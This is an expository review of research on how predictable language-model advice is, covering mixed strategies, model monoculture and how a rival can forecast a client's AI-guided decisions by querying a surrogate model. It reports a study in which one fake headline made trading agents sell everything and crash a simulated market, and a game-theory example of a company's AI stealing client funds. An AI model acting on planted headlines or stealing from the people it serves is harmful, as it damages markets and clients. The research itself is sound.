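| Model | Used the tool | Chose Top with the tool available | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool available |
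|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55% | 26% | None detected |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58% | 24% | None detected |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99% | 24% | 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92% | 53% | 56% | 14% |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at *k* = 2 but in only 7% at the higher prizes. Gemini and Qwen3.8 also used it less as the prize, and with it the temptation to play predictably, grew. The averages hide the fact that most of Gemma 4's improvement came from the games with *k* = 2. At *k* = 8, a Column player who knew its habits could still earn about a third more than in equilibrium.

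Nemotron failed in the other skill. It used the tool to draw at random almost every time, but with the wrong probabilities. As Column at *k* = 8, it chose Left in 31% of replies instead of 12.5%. Without the tool, it had lost so much because it usually picked the first action listed. When that was Left, an opponent who chose Top usually collected $800, compared with an average of $187.50 in equilibrium.

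The "none detected" results do not rule out a gain of up to about 4% against Haiku and 9% against Luna. Foster estimated a gain of 3.7% against Luna with the tool, almost the same as the 3.9% against Qwen3.8. Only the Qwen3.8 estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, because Foster collected four times as many replies from each open model as from each commercial one. The estimate for Haiku was slightly negative.

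### How many replies an opponent needs

Foster did not calculate the minimum number of replies an opponent needs to exploit a model, but the method gives an upper bound. For each prompt, Foster used half of the replies to choose the opponent's action and measured its earnings against the other half. The opponent therefore saw 20 replies per prompt from each open model and five from each commercial one. Five replies were enough for the gains of 16% to 26% against the commercial models without the tool.

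A few replies are enough when the model leans strongly toward one option. If it chooses Top 95% of the time, Top will be the majority among five replies 99.9% of the time. If it chooses Top 55% of the time, Top will be the majority among five replies only 59% of the time, and the opponent needs about 270 replies to identify the lean correctly 95% of the time. For a Column player in Foster's game, discovering a 55% lean raises earnings by about 3%. So the leans that are most profitable to exploit also take the fewest replies to detect, and a client whose advisor leans only slightly gets some protection from the number of replies an opponent would need.

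These figures assume that the opponent has the exact prompt, including the order of the options. Foster also calculated the opponent's play after the event, and leaves open whether real opponents would learn to exploit such biases over time.

### Recognising a game that calls for chance

Lingyu Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) had already separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. Its game is based on an old Chinese story about the general Tian Ji, who raced his horses against a rival's. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and uses each horse once. In every round, both players pick a horse at the same time. The faster horse earns its player one point, and a tie earns each player half a point.

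Picking at random from the horses that remain is an equilibrium strategy. Against a player who does this, each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to meet any of the player's seven, so the opponent averages 3.5 of the seven points whatever order it races them in. This is easy to miss because the game seems to reward clever schemes, such as sacrificing a slow horse to waste one of the opponent's fast ones.

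Before each move, the program offered the model a randomly chosen horse, which it could accept or ignore, so accepting was a sign that the model had decided to randomize. Yang ran five models with three prompts. One told the story and encouraged clever play, one was neutral, and one identified uniform random choice as the equilibrium. The weaker models, such as ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, kept to fixed schemes with all three prompts. The stronger ones, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, randomized mainly when the prompt identified the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong. With the story prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, but rejected the idea as it reasoned further.

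The stronger models stopped randomizing against the weaker ones. This is good play when an opponent really is predictable, because equilibrium play would win less. The evidence is thin, since each pair of models played only ten tournaments and none of the models is recent, but it agrees with Foster's evidence that a model with access to random choices may still not recognize that it should use them.

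Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked inside language models to see how they choose a move, but they studied a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in that game earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is a pure strategy in which both defect. Their three larger models cooperated in every round when asked for an immediate answer. The researchers converted the activity at each of a model's internal layers into the answer it would give if processing stopped there. In Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, the early layers leaned towards defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, before the final layer cut it to 39%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the final probability of cooperating was 82%.

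Fixing a single component of that activity moved the smallest model from certain defection to 92.5% cooperation. The effect depended on vocabulary. With the actions renamed Circle and Square, the larger models no longer cooperated every time. The late rise was also stronger in the base model, so post-training weakened this departure from equilibrium instead of causing it.

None of this explains why the models fail to mix. Changing the same component had no reliable effect on choices in matching pennies. The researchers also generated twelve games whose only equilibrium is mixed, using the Circle and Square labels, and no model came near equilibrium in any of them. Removing a bias towards cooperation would not have helped, because the words that trigger it were already absent from these games.

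The training text is a more likely source. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that human writing mostly presents strategies as pure, so training data contains few examples of correct mixing. For example, a poker commentator explains why a player should have bluffed in a particular hand, but rarely says that the player should bluff there 30% of the time. A model trained on such commentary can discuss poker fluently without betting at the frequencies that equilibrium requires.

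### Opponents that learn during play

Few published tests set a language model against an opponent that learns during play. Many more use opponents with fixed rules, and even those can beat a model. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) ran a rock-paper-scissors tournament among six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 50 rounds per match. They raised the stakes when rock met scissors, so the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next move depended on whether the model had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people.

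The models then played two simple programs. The first repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. Models finished an average of 4.5 wins ahead of it, better than people did. The second repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. People finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead of this program, while the models finished 6.4 behind. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished an average of 20 wins behind. The second program did not adapt to its opponents, so the models' habits must have happened to suit its rule.

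The clearest test with learning opponents gives a more favourable result. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Eight of the 15 opponents were programs that counted patterns in the player's moves and countered the move those patterns predicted. The simplest tracked how often the player repeated or changed its move. The most complex also used the previous result and the previous change.

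The two hardest programs exploited people and GPT OSS 120B, which both won less often than random play would have. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 avoided exploitation and won slightly more often than random play. Across all the programs, these three models also learned faster than people and won more. A model that reads the full history of a game can apparently avoid being exploited by an opponent that is learning from the same history.

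However, it did not do so by mixing. Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave about 49% probability to the move Flash made, compared with 33% for a random player. Some of that regularity was good play, because many opponents were predictable and so were the best replies to them. But an opponent that looked for the regularity could also use it. The best-fitting programs all described players who track an opponent's habits without considering that the opponent may be tracking theirs.

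The counting programs were also weaker than the rival in Leeds and Bristol, because each started with no data and saw only one game. A rival with a surrogate model could give it the moves so far, ask for the next move a hundred times and counter the most common answer. West and Potts's opponent did something close to this and beat every model it played at rock-paper-scissors. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a current model with a random-number tool.

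Poker should be a good test, since good players have to bluff at random and adjust to each other. *Game Arena* (2026) has language models play two-player Texas hold'em and reveals both hands after every deal, so that each model can learn the other's habits faster. *Poker Arena* (2026) uses the game to profile models' reasoning and memory. But a match between two language models measures which is stronger, not how much either would lose to an opponent built to exploit it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes such an opponent, a poker program that learns from past hands how to exploit weak play. Its developers tested it in two miniature versions of poker, against weak strategies they had written by hand.

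## Do different models give the same advice?

The appliance maker's rival queried the same chatbot that the managing director used. If the director switches to another developer's chatbot and the rival doesn't notice, the rival's Leeds campaign targets the right city only as often as the new chatbot recommends Leeds. If that is still 80% of the time, the rival can predict the director's choice just as well without querying the same model.

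Researchers often compare models by their agreement rate, the probability that one reply from each gives the same answer. An opponent that asks its own model once and prepares for whatever it recommends would guess right at the same rate. An opponent that asks many times and prepares for the most common answer usually does better. For example, if two models each recommend Leeds 60% of the time and Bristol 40%, their replies match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but an opponent that prepares for Leeds, the most common answer, is right 60% of the time.

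### Naming a city or a colour

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open-ended requests, such as to name any city, colour or disease. Each model answered each request 50 times in separate conversations. In one version, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the others, they earned a reward for matching another participant or for differing from one. People were never paired with models.

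| Agreement rate | Two people | Two copies of one model | Pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Pairs of different models agreed considerably less often than copies of one model, but still more often than pairs of people in all three versions. Using different models reduced agreement most when the models were trying to differ. In that version, most of their written reasoning was about choosing something obscure, yet copies of one model often chose the same obscure answer. Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93% of the time in that version.

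A real opponent would be harder to avoid than the other player in this experiment, who was also trying to give a different answer. On the other hand, a request to name a flower comes with no context that might lead a model away from its usual answer. Telling the models to think thoroughly before giving any valid answer lowered agreement to 45% between copies of the same model and 26% between different models.

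### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that models resemble each other in longer replies. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, and reported 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. A separate network then scored pairs of replies for similarity, with scores near 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing.

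The average similarity among one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some replies overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. The 25 models' metaphors about time formed two main groups when plotted, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

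Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, because developers keep their training details private. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other models. In one documented case, models from two other developers wrote the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 Think.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. They reanalysed replies from 43 of the original models and collected new replies from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

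One objection is that Jiang and colleagues used a weak baseline. They compared their similarity scores with those for replies to unrelated requests, which average about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times as many. The models' replies are therefore more alike than a shared topic explains, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

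The original work also lacks a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so models that do so may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also found more than two groups. On the original replies, one clustering method found more than 40 groups, and two others found four or five. The original plot reduced the data to two dimensions, and two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data.

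Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues reject Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that only changes in training can restore variety. Jiang and colleagues drew this conclusion after a sampling method intended to increase variety made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the request on 12 topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety across all the models' replies. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the replies that a labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the number of replies that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled.

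But in the same critique, 80.5% of the 750 new replies about time used the river, compared with 90.2% in the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues present this as a correction, because the replies show one dominant metaphor with many rare ones rather than two clusters. The correction makes little difference to an opponent. The share of the most common answer is the most useful figure for an opponent because it determines the success rate, and rare answers hardly reduce it. Among replies that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so someone who guessed "river" without knowing which of the 15 models had written the reply would usually be right. However, time was one of the most predictable topics, and a rival who predicts a metaphor causes no financial loss.

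### Advice on strategy and on life

The "trendslop" research, which Levina (2026) summarized in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, comes closer to the appliance maker's situation. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Levina made seven leading models choose between two options in each of seven common business dilemmas:

- exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths
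- centralizing or decentralizing
- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation (offering something distinctive) or commodification (competing on low cost)
- automating jobs or augmenting workers with technology

*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers ran 15,000 simulations with models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the prompt, which sometimes asked for pros and cons first. According to the summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, almost all the models recommended differentiation over low cost, and they nearly always preferred augmenting workers to automating their jobs. They also favoured the long term, even where short-term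 measures might decide whether the company survived. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often left a strong preference in place. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the biases only modestly.

Models differed notably on only one dilemma, where ChatGPT tended to favour exploring while other models leaned towards exploiting existing strengths. A rival would need to know which chatbot the client used to predict that choice, but for most of the other dilemmas it could query any leading chatbot.

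The forced choice probably makes the advice look more predictable than it is in practice. When the models could answer freely, they often recommended both options at once, and a rival can learn little from that.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares personal advice from models with advice from people, a comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. The study presented 1,280 situations described on Reddit to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A smaller model sorted the replies into five approaches: constructive comfort, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that encourages avoidance, and harsh criticism that offers no way forward. Constructive comfort made up 91.3% to 99.8% of each model's replies, compared with 46.2% of the replies that Reddit users wrote and selected. The effective number of approaches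 was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. Using other models as judges changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

In Olmo 3, most of the increase in constructive comfort came during supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 27% of the base model's replies to 70%. It reached 78% after DPO and fell to 74% in the finished model.

The comparison is between each model and many different people, and one person who answered all 1,280 posts might also have given fairly uniform advice. Some of the variety in the human replies also came from bad advice. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo to imitate those replies, its advice became as varied as the humans', but much of its comfort became avoidance and much of its challenge became cynicism. People with experience of giving advice ranked the imitating model's replies above the ordinary model's only about a quarter of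 the time.

An opponent can also predict less from a shared approach than from a shared recommendation. For example, a landlord could be fairly confident that a tenant's chatbot will be reassuring, whichever company made it, but not know whether it will tell the tenant to move out or go to court.

### Where models differ

The strongest evidence that models differ in their advice comes from games. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found substantial differences between model families. Some families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so an opponent that studied the wrong family could prepare for the wrong move. But the researchers could also forecast a model's behaviour in new scenarios after seeing it in only five to ten others,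 explaining about half of the variation on average. The differences therefore protect a client only until the opponent has studied the right model.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. The models behaved much more alike in games of coordination and competition. Affonso suggests that models learn similar logic from their training text, while each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are.

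Some of the differences would matter a great deal to an opponent. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth. An opponent predicting Gemini's last move would usually be wrong if it used Claude, but always right if it used Gemini itself.

An opponent who predicts a model's advice from an older version of that model can also be wrong. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

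Affonso also reports that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. They can still be predictable, because Foster and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that models can reach an even split by alternating. In rock-paper-scissors, Wang and colleagues tested whether short programs describing one player's habits also described another's. After they refitted a program's numerical settings, it could predict Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.1 almost as well as the program that fitted that model best. The program for GPT OSS 120B did not carry over, and programs for the models predicted people less well. An opponent could apparently learn the form of a model's habits from a competitor's model, but would need some of the target's own moves to fit the settings.

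How much models differ therefore depends on the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates what share of the measurable variation in a behaviour is specific to each model. The share was about 4% for which subjects the models found difficult, since they mostly struggled with the same ones, and about 97% for the decisions they made as agents in different situations. No one has published such a figure for a choice like Leeds or Bristol.

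Choosing among the best models may not add much variety. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision that followed the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared what remained. More capable pairs of models were more alike in what remained, while having the same developer made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the developer. But it gives a client little reason to expect protection from switching between two leading chatbots, at least for decisions of this kind.

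### Worse together, without an opponent

Giving everyone the same advice can do harm even when no one is trying to predict it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

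Suppose there are three applicants and one of them is a star. A human evaluator ranks the star first with probability 2/3, second with probability 1/6 and third with probability 1/6. For the algorithm the probabilities are 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The other two applicants are equally good, and their order is random. Each firm's chance of hiring the star is as follows:

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
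|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 45.8% | 42.7% |
| Algorithm | 51.0% | 43.8% |

The algorithm is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.8% chance of hiring the star, down from 45.8% when both used human evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm misses the star, the second firm has a 75% chance of hiring them with an independent evaluator, but only 50% if both firms use the algorithm, because the second firm then works from the same mistaken ranking.

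Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any human evaluator, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose and that leaves both worse off, provided two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either must be better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. A much more accurate algorithm can still improve the result for everyone.

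The losses may be small. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms screen applicants with equally accurate AI tools. If one tool reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both tools read the same documents. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

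The same arithmetic limits what a client gains from collecting several opinions. If *N* advisors are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates works as well as having

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent advisors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of forecasters running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent ones. Combining different models helps more. Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging over any number of different models could at best cut the variance of their leftover habits roughly in half, which is what two independent models would achieve.

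### Choosing the less crowded side

Similar choices do even more harm when crowding is penalized. In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides at the same time, and those on the less popular side win. Commuters choosing between two roads face a similar problem. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 AI agents play the game repeatedly, with each winner gaining a point and everyone else losing one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them saw which side had won each of the last three rounds.

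| Agents using Pro | Pro's average score per round | Flash-Lite's average score per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

The scores are negative because there are always more losers than winners. Eleven players who tossed coins would each lose about 0.25 per round, so a group made up entirely of the stronger model did clearly worse than chance. A single Pro agent had a small advantage, but it disappeared when a second one joined. With six Pro agents, the weaker model did much better.

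Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose each ordinary player leans towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε, and each strong player spots the lean and chooses the other side with probability *q*. If strong players make up a share *f* of the group, the ordinary players push the vote one way by 2ε(1 − *f*) and the strong players push it back by (2*q* − 1)*f*. The strong players win until the two are equal, at

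*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

Beyond that share, the strong players become the majority, and a higher *q* increases their losses. The researchers estimated ε at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737, which gives a threshold of 14%. In the experiment, the advantage disappeared at about 13%.

This was a pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs for each group. The single Pro agent's advantage could easily be due to chance, and the losses at six agents would also appear if Pro agents followed a shared rule unrelated to the crowd. Giving every agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, partly because the agents rarely followed it.

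In financial markets, whether similarity among traders does harm depends on the information they share. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then showed all the agents commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were models, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

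Someone who knows how the models react could profit without predicting any particular client's advice. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave one fake headline to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold their entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Without any attacker, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic trading halts and strict loss limits, both outside the model's control, prevented the headline crashes and kept the other crash from deepening.

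## What can an opponent learn by querying a similar model?

To predict the appliance maker's decision, its rival must choose a surrogate model, guess what the maker typed, sample replies, and estimate the most likely recommendation. The rival must then prepare for that recommendation and revise its estimates after seeing what the maker does. Sampling replies takes little effort, so the hard part is usually guessing the maker's circumstances.

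### Choosing a model and writing the prompt

The rival might learn which chatbot the client uses from a job advertisement or a former employee. It may also be able to identify the chatbot from the client's own text. The security company GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from each of 40 language models and built simple statistical models of which character tends to follow which. On new passwords, these identified the right language model 55% of the time and the right developer 65%. If the rival still can't tell, it can query several popular chatbots and see whether they agree.

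Next, the rival writes the prompt it thinks the client wrote. It knows the client's products, its rough size and the two cities, but not the client's budget, the documents the managing director uploaded, or any instructions that the client's software adds to each question. Even the order in which the director listed the cities can matter, as order did in Foster's games. The rival should therefore write several plausible versions.

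### How many replies to sample

Suppose the rival has the right model and the right prompt, and the model recommends Leeds with probability 0.8. If the rival samples five replies, the majority recommend Leeds whenever at least three do, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

| Replies sampled | Chance that the majority recommend Leeds | Chance of predicting the client's advice |
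|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% |
| 9 | 98% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The last column is lower because the client may draw the less likely answer. After five replies, further sampling can add only about three percentage points.

Model replies cost very little. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimated that a study with about 200,000 programming replies from five leading models would cost about $1,160, or about 0.6 cents per reply. Replies from a model that reasons at length cost more, but a hundred of them would still cost almost nothing compared with an advertising campaign.

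### Facts that queries cannot reveal

Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the client has a warehouse under contract in Bristol. It runs one set of conversations that mention a warehouse and another that doesn't. The model recommends Leeds in 83% of replies without the warehouse and in 5% with it. The rival therefore estimates the chance that the client is told Leeds as 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 60%. Its advantage over a coin toss has fallen from 33 percentage points to 10. A million more conversations would make the 83% and the 5% more precise, but the rival still wouldn't know whether the client has the warehouse.

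In general, if *c* stands for everything the client might have told the model, the rival's best possible success rate is

max over *a* of [sum over *c* of P(*c*) × π(*a* | *c*)]

where P(*c*) is the probability the rival gives to each possible context and π(*a* | *c*) is the probability that the model recommends action *a* in that context. Queries estimate π, but the rival has to get P from somewhere else. Ignorance of the context protects the client only if the context changes the advice. If the warehouse lowered the share of Leeds only from 83% to 75%, the rival would be right 81% of the time without knowing whether the warehouse existed.

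As in the example of the three unequal roads, the rival must also consider how much damage each campaign would do. Even if the chance of Leeds is 60%, the rival should campaign in Bristol if a well-aimed campaign there would do twice as much damage.

Finally, the rival can learn from what the company does. If the company follows the advice and opens in Bristol, the probability that it has a warehouse there rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.17), or about 71%. Suppose the company asks the same chatbot next year where to put a repair centre, and the warehouse affects that answer in the same way. The rival can then predict Bristol with a 72% chance of being right.

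### Learning from past moves alone

An ambusher with no access to any language model can still learn from the roads that earlier convoys took. A family of methods called no-regret learning guarantees how well this works. Regret is the difference between what the ambusher would have caught on the single best road, chosen with hindsight, and what it did catch. After *T* trips,

regret = max over *a* of [sum over *t* of *u*(*a*, *x*ₜ)] − sum over *t* of *u*(*a*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

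where *x*ₜ is the road the convoy took on trip *t*, *a*ₜ is the road where the ambusher waited, and *u* is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A no-regret method makes regret divided by *T* approach zero as *T* grows, whatever the convoys do. The statistician James Hannan proved in 1957 that such methods exist.

In one simple version, the ambusher gives every road an equal weight at the start. After each trip it multiplies the weight of the road the convoy used by a fixed number greater than 1, and it picks its next road at random in proportion to the weights. With *n* roads and a well-chosen multiplier, its expected regret per trip is at most

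√(ln *n* / 2*T*)

If there are four roads and the planner uses one of them on 80% of trips, the ambusher will on average catch at least 54% of convoys over 10 trips, 72% over 100 and 77% over 1,000, compared with 25% if it chose roads at random. If the planner uses all four roads equally often, ambushing any single road won't catch much more than 25% of convoys, so the history is almost useless to the ambusher.

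The guarantee compares the ambusher only with one who always waits on the best single road. A planner that strictly alternates between two roads is completely predictable, yet an ambusher who always waits on one of them catches only half its convoys. The ambusher can do better by choosing among rules instead of roads, such as waiting on whichever of the two roads the last convoy did not use. With 1,000 rules, the ambusher's catch rate over 100 trips is on average at most 19 percentage points below that of the best rule. One rule can be to wait where a surrogate model predicts the convoy will go. An opponent can therefore use both queries and history and, over enough trips, do nearly as well as with the better of the two.

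The guarantee means nothing for a single trip, and a rival can learn little from a company that opens one branch a year. But if many companies follow the same chatbot, the rival can learn from all their moves. Models' habits may also last long enough to be worth learning. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. *AI Arms and Influence* found striking parallels in newer models that played out nuclear crises. But Affonso found that cooperation changed greatly between versions of one developer's models, so an opponent would need to check that an old habit survived an update.

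### Paying to simulate the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) gave one player in an ordinary game an extra action, which is to simulate the other player. Using it reduces the simulator's own payoff by *c*, but the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and makes a best response. They proved that in a zero-sum game, whatever the size of *c*, the player who can simulate gets at least the value of the original game, and the other player gets at most what it would have had without simulation.

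If a planner picks among four roads at random with equal probability, perfect simulation of the planner raises an ambusher's chance of catching the convoy from 25% to 100%. Simulation is therefore worth up to three-quarters of a convoy per trip on average. Randomizing doesn't protect the planner, because the simulation reveals which road was drawn.

Being simulated can help a player who needs to be trusted. In the paper's main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. Honest management would earn $50,000, which she and the company would split, but the AI could steal everything, so she refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the company has it steal 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Over a wide range of costs,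 cheaper simulation leads the company to steal less often. Alice simulates no more often, because her rate has to keep the company indifferent between honesty and theft.

An opponent who queries a surrogate model normally learns the probabilities of an advisor's answers, but not which answer the client will draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this weaker kind of simulation. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent gains nothing from learning that a program plays each move a third of the time, but could win every round by learning the program's next move.

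In the game with four equal roads, suppose an ambusher starts with no idea of the planner's habits. Learning how likely the planner is to take each road is worth as much to the ambusher as the planner's exploitability, which is zero if the planner mixes evenly and 0.55 of a convoy if the planner takes one road 80% of the time. In the second case, also learning which road the planner has actually drawn would add only another 0.2. If the advisor always gives the same answer, its probabilities already reveal the road.

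The hidden draw also removes the benefit of simulating in a similar trust game, where the honest profit is $40,000. Alice breaks even on trusting an AI that steals one time in six, so once she has paid to simulate, she will still trust one that steals slightly less often than that. The company therefore has no reason to make the AI more honest. Alice would never earn back the cost of simulating, so she refuses to deal.

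Both papers assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate. A rival that has the wrong model or leaves out the warehouse has a less accurate simulation, and neither paper covers how much worse off that leaves the rival.

### Does private context already randomize the advice?

A client might not need to randomize if the accounts its managing director uploads and the director's choice of words already make the AI's advice look random to a rival. In Harsanyi's purification result, small private differences in players' payoffs likewise make their choices look random to opponents.

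Private aims can change what a model does. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. In two versions, the players set their own aims and avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times, but an adversary that queried the same model without Red's instruction would probably have expected restraint.

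Facts about the options can outweigh a model's habits too. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always recommended well-known brands when products were otherwise identical. When the products differed in quality, this preference disappeared, and the product details explained 82% of the variation in recommendations. But mixing matters most when the options are close. If neither public nor private facts separate Leeds from Bristol, the model's habit determines its recommendation, and a rival can measure that habit.

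*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that descriptions of a company's culture also had substantial effects on advice about sustainability. The trendslop researchers found that company details had much weaker effects on advice about broad strategy. Rogelberg quotes their warning that a model can "sound highly tailored to your situation" while steering the client towards a few fashionable ideas.

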